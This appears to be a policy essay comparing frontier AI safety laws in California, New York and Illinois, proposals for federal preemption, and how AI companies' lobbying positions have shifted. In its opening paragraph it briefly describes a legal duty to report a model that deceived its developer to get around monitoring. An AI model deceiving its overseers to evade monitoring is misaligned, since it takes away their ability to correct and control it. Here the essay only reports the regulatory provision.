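| File a statement of ownership and contacts | Not required | Every two years | Every year | Two filings, both updated every year |
| Protect whistleblowers | Required | Not required | Required | One policy written to meet both laws |

If a developer has good reason to believe that one of its models has deceived it to get around its monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, it has 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. It can send the same facts to all three states within 72 hours, and each state lets it file corrections later. The shorter deadline is a heavier burden than California's, but it would be just as heavy if New York were the only state with a law.

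The same is true of audits. Illinois requires one and the other two states allow it, so a developer that hires an auditor to comply with Illinois law doesn't violate theirs. A company can comply with all three states' rules on these duties by following the strictest one on each point. The laws would conflict in the strong sense only if one state banned what another required, for example if New York required a company to publish a document that California required it to keep secret.

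Lawyers who advise companies describe these state laws differently. Levi and colleagues wrote that the Illinois law adds to "an emerging patchwork" of state laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three states as having created "what is essentially a national framework". DLA Piper (2026) found the three laws very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audits. The texts support Crowell & Moring's description better because most of their wording is the same, although Levi and colleagues are right that a company has to check each law separately.

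The similarity may not last. New York's new AI office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, which no other state would have to copy. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. If California's legislature raised the threshold to 10^27 operations and Illinois kept the old one, a developer could need a safety framework in Illinois for a model that California's law no longer covered. The laws already differ in smaller ways. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's act applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's law has no such limit.

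The reply is stronger for chatbot laws. Babwah Brennen counted 14 new state laws on companion chatbots and similar products in the first half of 2026, eight in states under full Republican control and six in states under full Democratic control. Most require a warning that the chatbot is not human, but legislators disagree over age verification and parental supervision, and stricter requirements are more common in bills that Republicans support. An operator could follow the strictest rules everywhere, but it would then have to check users' ages even in states that had decided not to require it. The chatbot laws can also apply to small companies, unlike the heaviest duties in the frontier laws.

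### What the differences cost and what they buy

The third premise is plausible, but its supporters rarely quantify it. Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, announced a study by a trade association of technology companies. In the announcement, the association warned that inconsistent rules "can increase compliance costs" and create legal uncertainty, but gave no figure.

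A frontier developer has to deal with officials in three states, who may interpret the same wording differently. New York and Illinois each charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law. A company could also face a penalty of up to $1 million in each state, or $3 million in all, for a single failure to follow its own safety framework.

How much this matters depends on how many states pass laws. If each state's law cost a developer $2 million a year in legal work and filings, a developer that only just qualifies, with $500 million in revenue, would spend a little over 1 percent of its revenue complying with three states' laws and 20 percent complying with fifty. Spending 20 percent would be a serious burden, but that figure assumes that every law costs as much as the first. If states copy each other, later laws should cost far less.

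The fourth premise is the weakest because it treats all differences alike. New York and Illinois both want a list of everyone who owns 5 percent or more of a privately held developer, but they want it renewed on different schedules. It is hard to see how the different schedules make anyone safer, so a company has a good case for asking the two states to agree on one form. Illinois also differs from other states by requiring audits, but it does so because it wanted outsiders to check whether developers follow their own safety plans. California has no audit requirement, so no state could have one if every state had to match California.

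Companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws should therefore say which differences they object to. Fixing duplicate forms would not require changing the safety rules, but a company that objects to any state going further than the others is asking for a limit on how strict state rules can be.

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom, August 2025

Before any state had a frontier safety law, OpenAI's most detailed proposal for harmonization was in Lehane's letter to California's governor of 11 August 2025, when SB 53 was before the state Assembly. Lehane asked the state to treat a frontier developer as compliant with its requirements if the developer signed a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the European Union's Code of Practice, or entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute. Companies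 can use the Code to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the Code, and it already had an agreement with CAISI, so it would apparently have qualified immediately.

There is a reasonable case for this kind of recognition. A company that has written a safety framework for the EU should not have to write a second one for California if the first contains everything California requires. Lehane also argued that federal testers have security expertise and access to sensitive information that no state can match. That is true, but it would be a better argument against a bill that required California to test models. SB 53 required companies to publish their own frameworks and report incidents, and the state does not need classified information to receive those reports.

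Lehane's proposal was weak because he asked California to count signing the EU Code or an agreement with CAISI as compliance. He did not propose that the company also have to keep to what it signed, or that the substitute be as strict as the state's own rules. The CAISI agreement was the weaker option because it was voluntary, while the EU Code rests on a binding law that European officials can enforce. But even the Code could not fully replace SB 53. The main point of SB 53 was publication, and the Code calls for publishing safety documents only as far as necessary to assess or reduce risk.

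The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the letter "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning an attempt to choose the easiest regulator. The letter can't prove that motive, but the effect on California would have been much as the critic described, because the main targets of the state's law could have avoided it by signing something else.

SB 53 shows how the idea could work without that flaw. The final text lets a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's incident reporting. The federal standard must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that chooses this route complies with California law only to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and violates California law if it doesn't meet it. New York adopted nearly the same clause but also requires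 copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal substitute for its entire act if the federal rule includes equivalent audits.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, includes a looser form of recognition. As introduced in February, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would shield a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could also satisfy those conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements or by making a qualifying agreement with a federal agency. Besides removing duplicate paperwork, such a rule would deprive people harmed by a careless developer of their claim against it.

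### The claim about small firms

Lehane also asked Newsom to protect start-ups from rules that large companies are better able to bear. OpenAI's post about the letter the next day said, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Lehane warned against a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", referring to a 1970 law that OpenAI said had made it dramatically harder to build housing in the state.

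Critics answered that SB 53 covered only large developers. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, notes that Lehane's letter never mentioned the bill by name and that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was among those who criticised the letter. The bill's history supports the critics. In July, a month before the letter, committee staff of the California State Assembly described an amendment that limited "large developer" to companies that met the existing threshold for computing power and also had more than $100 million in annual revenue. Its stated purpose was to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September, lawmakers had raised the revenue figure to $500 million.

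The critics' answer is slightly wrong, because the final form of SB 53 places some duties on frontier developers below the revenue threshold. They must publish a basic report about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But these duties apply only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, and very few early-stage teams could pay for that. OpenAI was asking for an exemption that the bill, in effect, already contained. Its argument about small firms might have helped if legislators had been planning to remove the threshold, but it was misleading about the bill in front of Newsom.

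Anthropic shared OpenAI's worry about differing state laws but reached the opposite conclusion. Four weeks after Lehane's letter, it wrote that frontier safety would be better handled federally than by "a patchwork of state regulations". In the same paragraph, it endorsed SB 53 because it expected AI to advance before Washington acted. SB 53 would apply to both companies in the same way, so the worry alone does not explain OpenAI's position.

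### Reverse federalism

By July 2026, with three state laws signed, OpenAI had stopped treating state action as the problem. Lehane now described it as a route to a national standard, which he called reverse federalism. States would pass laws that mirrored one another, creating a national standard in practice that Congress could later adopt. He listed the core elements as a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

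This is matching, unlike the 2025 proposal, in which OpenAI asked California to accept substitutes for its own rules. Now OpenAI was asking other states to copy those rules, and to copy the strictest version on audits, which only Illinois required. A company that wanted matching only to weaken the rules would have recommended California's law, which doesn't require audits.

Lehane was less clear about what states could add. He wrote that legislators often include extra provisions to win votes, and that without discipline the country risked "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws hard for regulators to enforce and confusing for consumers. He warned separately against "mission creep", meaning states managing national security risks or carrying out highly technical reviews. He accepted that state laws would not all be identical. But if a state should adopt three elements and resist adding a fourth,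 the list is in effect a maximum, though OpenAI can only recommend it. He did not say whether New York's 72-hour deadline or its ownership statements counted as creep.

He also repeated the concern about start-ups, writing that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources that small companies could better spend on safety. This concern was as weak as it had been a year earlier, because all three laws imposed their main duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

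OpenAI loosened its position within two months. In September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place" and that states should raise their standards until Congress acts. This comes close to rejecting a ceiling. OpenAI had also asked California for a duty, absent from all three laws, that would require developers to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached without permission. If California alone adopted it, its law would differ from New York's and Illinois's, and companies would have one more rule to track. OpenAI evidently thought the duty was worth that difference, which is hard to reconcile with the view that differences between states are bad in themselves.

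In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it "has supported" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, so the statement can describe its position on that bill only after it became law.

### The first state law

Concern about conflicting state laws explains why a company would ask states to write matching laws, but it explains opposition to the first such law much less well. OpenAI raised this objection against SB 1047 thirteen months before Newsom signed SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state law on frontier safety.

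OpenAI could answer that it was anticipating laws in other states. The number of state AI bills had more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, and other legislatures often copy California. If each had changed the text a little, the first law would have started the patchwork. The fear was reasonable in 2024, and by August 2025 there was better evidence for it. New York's legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that differed from SB 53 on penalties, deadlines and the release of dangerous models, and Hochul had not yet decided what to do with it.

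California's SB 53 made state laws more alike, contrary to the fear that they would conflict. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it. New York then rewrote its act to resemble California's, and Illinois followed both. A company that wanted uniform state rules therefore had good reason to help write the first law and then ask other states to copy it. OpenAI came to support this approach only after all three governors had signed their states' laws.

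A company might still oppose a first law because other states could copy its flaws. If SB 1047 had become law, other states might have copied its penalties tied to training costs and its rules for operators of computing clusters, and OpenAI would have had to comply with them in several states. That would be a good reason to try to change those provisions, but it is an objection to the bill's contents, and OpenAI's letter did not make it. SB 1047 also included versions of all three elements that OpenAI later called essential: published safety protocols, incident reports and annual independent audits. In 2024 the company could have had those elements in a single state law, with no other state law to conflict with it.

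Defeating the first state law avoids a patchwork only if other states pass no laws either. Frontier developers would then have no binding safety rules unless Congress passed some, so the strength of OpenAI's objection in 2024 depended on how likely Congress was to act and whether the company backed binding federal rules.

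## The reply that Congress should regulate AI, not the states

A company can oppose a state bill and still say that it wants binding rules, provided they come from Congress. The argument is that federal bodies are better placed than states to regulate frontier AI, so states should not regulate it until Congress acts. A company can accept the premise and reject the conclusion, as Anthropic did when it endorsed SB 53.

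### Why federal bodies might do it better

Supporters of the competence claim usually give four reasons: technical staff, classified information, national security and interstate commerce.

In opposing SB 1047, Kwon had argued that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts. To judge whether a model's advice about a pathogen would help an attacker, testers may also need classified information about weapons that most state employees are not cleared to read. Some responses to a dangerous model, such as controlling chip exports or negotiating with China, are available only to the federal government.

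The argument from commerce is mainly about fairness to people in other states. If California makes a company change its model, the model also changes for people in Ohio, who can't vote in California. Frazier warned a House Judiciary subcommittee that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI development for the whole country. But the Constitution does not bar a state law just because it affects companies elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

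These reasons for federal regulation are strong when a law involves testing models or ordering a company to stop using one, but weak when it requires companies to publish a safety framework, as SB 53 does. Some of the federal advantage also doesn't exist yet. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation in June 2026, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the blueprint's main requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, depend on methods that nobody has developed.

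### Whether states should wait

Even if Congress is better suited than the states to regulate AI, it doesn't follow that states should wait for it to act. That conclusion also requires that Congress will act soon enough for a state law to do little good in the meantime.

Waiting for Congress could do more harm than passing a state law too early. If a state legislates and Congress follows six months later, companies will have wasted some preparation, but Congress can override the state law whenever it likes. The public would go six years without rules if the state waited and Congress took that long, and the state couldn't recover that time. So even someone who thinks Congress will probably act soon has some reason to want a state law in case it doesn't.

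Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety when Kwon told Wiener in August 2024 to leave the matter to the federal government, and it still had not passed one by early December 2026.

States have often legislated before Congress. In the 1960s California adopted the country's first limits on exhaust emissions from new cars, and federal officials modeled nationwide limits on them, starting with the 1968 model year. Congress did not stop the other states from setting their own limits until 1967, when there were federal limits to replace them, and it let California seek permission for stricter ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes states as playing a similar role for frontier AI, trying out different approaches before Congress chooses one.

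A defender of waiting can answer that state laws make a federal law harder to pass, because legislators who have just passed a state law will fight to keep it. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) warned that the dispute over preemption endangered federal oversight of frontier AI. But state laws also give companies a reason to want Congress to act. According to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, the California Republican Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a House Democrat to support a bill preempting state AI laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which publishes commentary on legal policy, also expects preemption to require a bipartisan compromise. If no state had passed a frontier law, Obernolte would have had less reason to seek preemption, and Trahan would have had less bargaining power.

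OpenAI no longer argues that states should wait for Congress. In September 2026, on the same day that Lehane urged states to keep raising their standards, the company endorsed four more California bills. One of them sets up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and OpenAI endorsed it even though it preferred that Congress require such assessments.

### What a company accepts in return for losing state laws

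Several frontier companies say they prefer federal rules, so that preference alone reveals little about what any one of them wants. What a company will accept in exchange for the state laws reveals more. A company wants a different regulator if it accepts preemption only together with strong federal duties, but it wants less regulation if it accepts preemption with no duties at all, whatever it says about federal expertise. Strong duties here are binding, enforceable and at least as strict overall as the state laws they replace.

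Companies have had several federal options to respond to since early 2025.

| Option | Duties on frontier developers | Effect on state AI laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 | Voluntary federal review of models | Exempts participants from state rules on frontier model security | Not enacted |
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Blocks enforcement of most of them for ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99 votes to 1 |
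| Executive order, December 2025 | None | Directs federal officials to challenge them and propose preemption | Issued, but cannot itself repeal state laws |
| White House legislative framework, March 2026 | Very few | Asks Congress for broad preemption | A recommendation only |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits | Displaces laws on model development for three years | A draft, since rewritten as the FRONTIER Act |
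| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, audits, emergency orders | Displaces laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Not passed |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments | No legal effect | Signed |

### Preemption without duties, 2025

When the White House was collecting ideas for an AI action plan, OpenAI proposed that companies volunteer their models for review by the US AI Safety Institute. In return, they would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on frontier model security. Lehane said in an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2025) that the incentive was that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

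OpenAI fails the test here, because its proposal would have let a company escape binding state rules by joining a voluntary programme. In its favour, no state had a frontier safety law at the time, so OpenAI was not trying to shed duties it already had. Government testers might also have learned more from testing a model than a state would from reading a published plan. But in 2023 Altman had asked for tests that a model must pass, and a voluntary review is much weaker than that.

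The moratorium in the budget bill that the House passed in May 2025 went further. It would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. Ted Cruz led the effort in the Senate, where a later version used federal broadband money to get states to comply. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to approve a ban.

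Anthropic publicly opposed the moratorium. In a New York Times essay that June, Amodei called a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a national transparency standard instead. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published policies for managing dangerous capabilities, but no federal statute required them to. In a later statement, Amodei criticized the moratorium for blocking state action "without offering a federal alternative". He repeated that he preferred one federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, the main worry of the moratorium's supporters.

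On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. A ten-year pause on state laws would have done little to hurry Congress, because companies free of those laws would have had much less reason to ask for federal ones. The moratorium's supporters could say that they had wanted only to pause state laws while Congress wrote national ones, and some advocates of preemption did want national rules. Thierer, for instance, urged the House Judiciary Committee in September 2025 to adopt a national framework promptly.

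*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans made another attempt in November. In a letter, the California Democrat Doris Matsui opposed both this attempt and a planned executive order (Matsui, 2025). She cited favourable remarks about SB 53 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, including OpenAI's view that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". Quoting the companies was effective because there is little need to abolish a law that the companies it covers have welcomed. Congress left the ban out again. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, counts this as Congress's second overwhelming rejection of preemption.

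Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. He aimed for a "minimally burdensome national standard", told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws his officials considered onerous. He also told advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state laws in conflict with his policy (Mitchell, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, 2026). The order placed no safety duties on developers. It also could not repeal a state law, because a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to do that. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against each federal attempt at preemption since the order (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

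The legislative proposal followed on 20 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center of the Debate* (2026) stresses that the proposal changed no law. It was three pages long, and a speaker on a podcast transcribed by Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) described it as "very broad preemption" with "very little in the way of federal policy". A company that praised the proposal as the federal regulation it had always wanted would have been calling for very little actual regulation.

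### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released the first draft of their Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It was the first of these options to combine preemption with substantial duties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page draft. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. They would also have to report incidents and submit to audits by independent organisations licensed by CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

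In return, states would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate how people used them. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. The draft would also displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

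Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the floor under state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". The ACLU feared that it would also block state privacy and discrimination rules. Both objected mainly to the draft's scope, because it would have stopped states from regulating parts of AI development for which it offered no federal rule. The time limit partly answered this objection, since states would regain their powers after three years unless Congress renewed the ban.

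Other opponents wanted fewer duties. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected to the audits. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a rewritten version, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It sets three tiers of duties, and a company in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it. Revenue and spending are totals over the previous three years.

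| Tier | Which companies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year to check compliance, register with the government, report catastrophic risks from its models |
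| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a government-licensed organisation to assess continually whether its safeguards are good enough |

A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has less than $500 million in annual revenue would escape the main duties in the state laws. The FRONTIER Act's spending test would cover it once it had spent $50 million over three years.

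The bill also addresses the main weakness of SB 53, which is that it lets companies write their own rules. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the licensed organisations would judge a company's safeguards as well as whether it followed its own plan. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), each violation could cost up to $1 million per day, and the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could sue.

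If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years. This is not licensing, because no company would need permission to build or release a model. But it would give a federal agency something close to what Altman endorsed in 2023, the power to stop a developer.

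The standard for the licensed organisations is oddly generous, because it accepts safeguards if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under a literal reading, a model with $300 billion in expected benefits and $250 billion in expected catastrophic harm could pass, even if the company and its customers collected the benefits and strangers suffered the harm. Regulators might interpret the standard more strictly, but a developer could cite the text to challenge them.

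The preemption clause is narrower than the June draft's. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. They could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and enforce general laws, such as consumer protection laws, as long as they did not use those laws to regulate model development. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit over whether the clause covers obligations already in force, although the sponsors clearly intend it to.

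The narrower clause has no end date, whereas the June draft set a three-year limit. States would therefore keep more of their powers but lose the rest permanently unless Congress changed the law. The clause also has no delayed start, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits. For much of that year, states might be unable to enforce their framework rules even though the federal ones were not yet due.

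Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the rewritten bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* was less supportive, criticising the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the preemption clause does not list that subject. On balance, the federal duties look stricter than the state ones they would replace, so a company that supported the whole bill would pass the test.

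The bill would also benefit companies by making its own emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI complained that officials could restrict a model under doubtful legal powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for its developer. Companies that support the bill therefore give up less than its list of duties suggests.

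Congress had not passed HB9925 by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees on 23 July, and it had gone no further by early September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported that Congress was more willing to regulate AI but had no quick way to pass a law.

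Bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs if it did not pass before January. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections. On 7 December, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) still described a federal standard as something the new Congress could bring.

### Where the companies stand

OpenAI's position changed more than any other company's. In March 2025 it offered voluntary reviews in exchange for preemption. By June 2026 it wanted a federal law requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. OpenAI (2026) supported preempting state laws on the same risks "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". In July Lehane called Obernolte and Trahan's draft a "productive step forward". In September he asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national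 AI safety rules* (2026) reported that Congress was due to adjourn in December.

A week after that request, Lehane told lawmakers at a meeting in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal law requiring outside assessment. This support is much better evidence than the three bills Kwon listed in 2024.

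But a company can support parts of a bill and still oppose the rest, and most companies would like some part of this one. OpenAI would clearly pass the test if it supported the audits, penalties and emergency powers even in a version with no preemption. Lehane nearly promised this when he wrote that the company expected to back bills that "materially raise the safety bar" even when it would have designed them differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's criticism of the blueprint gives reason to doubt it, because OpenAI had specified preemption in much more detail than the methods and institutions its proposed duties would depend on. If Congress followed the blueprint as written, states could lose their laws before the federal duties worked.

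Anthropic has passed the test more consistently. It opposed the 2025 moratorium, and in June 2026 it asked Congress to require independent safety tests of companies' most powerful models. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asked for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter" dangerous releases. These requests move the company back towards the mandatory tests that Amodei requested in 2023.

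Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic wants state rules to stay in force unless Congress passes a law at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. Anthropic took this position even though it had reasons to keep quiet. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had fallen out with Trump, whose support it needed for its plans (The Star, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards*, 2026).

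The condition has the same drawback as Anthropic's fifteen requests on SB 1047. Congress is unlikely to adopt any company's whole framework, so Anthropic could find almost any federal bill too weak. The FRONTIER Act, for example, allows emergency orders only when a catastrophic risk is imminent, which is narrower than a general power to block dangerous releases. Anthropic would be easier to hold to its word if it said which of its proposals a federal law could omit. However, if Anthropic demanded too much, state laws would stay in place, the opposite of what the charge predicts.

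Google and Meta look worse, though the evidence about them is thinner. Google asked the White House in March 2025 to support preemption of state laws on frontier models, and lobbyists for both companies then pushed for a moratorium that included no federal duties. This fits the charge, but it doesn't show how either company would respond to a bill with strong duties, and NetChoice's objection to the audits can't be attributed to a particular member. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had split from both OpenAI and Google on AI safety legislation.

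There is less evidence of xAI's position. Musk supported SB 1047, which suggests that he did not think states should wait for Congress. But in December 2025 xAI sued California over its training-data law, which Obernolte and Trahan's first draft would have displaced. The company's main arguments concerned trade secrets and free speech. A company can object to disclosing its data and still accept duties on catastrophic risk, so neither episode shows whether xAI would want preemption without federal duties.

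Some companies also pay for their views on preemption through political groups known as super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after OpenAI backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, frontier AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later.

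The Accord and the FRONTIER Act both involve outside auditors, but they differ in what happens if an auditor finds that a company has ignored its own safety plan. Under the bill, the company would have to publish a redacted version of the audit report and send it to the government, and it could owe up to $1 million a day. It could not avoid these consequences by withdrawing. The Accord itself would impose no penalty on the company for breaking its promise, though the government might embarrass it or deny it contracts, and the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception.

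Voluntary commitments do have the advantage of speed. The companies promised to have auditors within about three months, whereas the bill would have given them a year after it became law. The Accord also leaves state laws in place, so a state loses nothing when a company signs it.

Signing the commitments is therefore weak evidence against the charge, which is about binding rules. Six companies with very different records on state and federal bills accepted the same commitments. Three weeks before the signing, Lehane wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". By that standard, OpenAI still needs a law.

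## Trade associations, campaign money and private lobbying

Companies signed the White House Accord in their own names, but trade associations, hired lobbyists and political groups conduct much of the fight over AI bills. A company can stay silent on a bill while one of these groups opposes it, and critics who count only the letters a company signs will miss this opposition. If they instead attribute every ally's letter to the company, they will blame some companies for positions those companies argued against.

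### When opposition can be attributed to a company

Critics who say a company opposed a bill through someone else need evidence that the company supported the other party's work and knew what position it was supporting. A bakery that hires a lobbyist to fight a bill on food labels has plainly done both. If the bakery instead belongs to a chamber of commerce with 3,000 members that fights the bill, the bakery may have asked for the chamber's letter opposing the bill, voted against the letter or never read it.

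The debate over AI bills involves four kinds of evidence, listed here from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own documents | What the company asked for, in its own words | Whether the request changed anything |
| The company's payments to a group | That the company chose to fund the group | Which of the group's activities it wanted |
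| An executive's personal donation | What one leader was willing to pay for | Whether the company agrees |
| Membership of an association | That the company pays dues and has not left | Whether it backed, opposed or ignored a particular letter |

A company that drafted its trade association's letter is about as responsible for it as if it had sent the letter itself. A company can also distance itself from a group it funds or belongs to by publicly disagreeing with it. Since this takes only a sentence on a website, a large member's silence counts slightly against it, although companies have ordinary reasons to avoid a dispute with an association whose help they need on tax or trade.

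### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The clearest evidence of a gap between a frontier company's public and private positions comes from OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 20 June 2023) describes documents that TIME magazine obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They included a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to EU officials in September 2022, while the AI Act was still a draft.

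The draft imposed its strictest duties, including traceability and human oversight, on "high risk" systems. In the white paper, OpenAI asked for several changes:

- General-purpose systems such as GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, should not count as high risk by default, though OpenAI accepted that customers could put them to high-risk uses.
- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have made a system high risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work. OpenAI thought the Act's labelling rules were enough.
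- Companies should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first waiting for officials to assess it.
- Some uses in education and employment should not count as high risk, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions for a person to check.

Each request is defensible, because almost any good writing tool produces text that looks human, and a company that finds its model giving dangerous answers should not have to wait for permission to fix it. But together the changes would have kept OpenAI's main products out of the strictest tier, and OpenAI cited its own safety measures as a reason. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summarised the message as "trust us to self-regulate".

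The European Parliament approved its version of the Act on 14 June 2023. This version dropped the earlier wording that treated general-purpose systems as inherently high risk and left out the amendment on authentic-looking content. It also exempted systems that merely assist human decisions, which Leufer said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Providers of "foundation models" (powerful models trained on large amounts of data) would instead have a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing the use of copyrighted material.

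Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, said of OpenAI, "They got what they asked for." OpenAI largely did, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar relief, so this doesn't show that OpenAI caused the changes. The Parliament's text also wasn't the final law, which put heavier duties on the most powerful general-purpose models.

An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company had sent its comments at the request of EU policymakers and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then. The spokesperson said OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI and had supported the separate category for foundation models.

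The dates matter in judging this reply.

| Date | OpenAI's private contacts with EU officials | Altman's public statements |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Staff say they worry about general-purpose systems counting as high risk | |
| September 2022 | OpenAI sends the white paper | |
| 31 March 2023 | Staff demonstrate ChatGPT's safety features | |
| 16 May 2023 | | Asks the US Senate for licensing |
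| 24 May 2023 | | Says in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it cannot comply with the Act |
| 26 May 2023 | | Says OpenAI has no plans to leave |
| May and June 2023 | | Calls for global AI regulation on a tour of world capitals |

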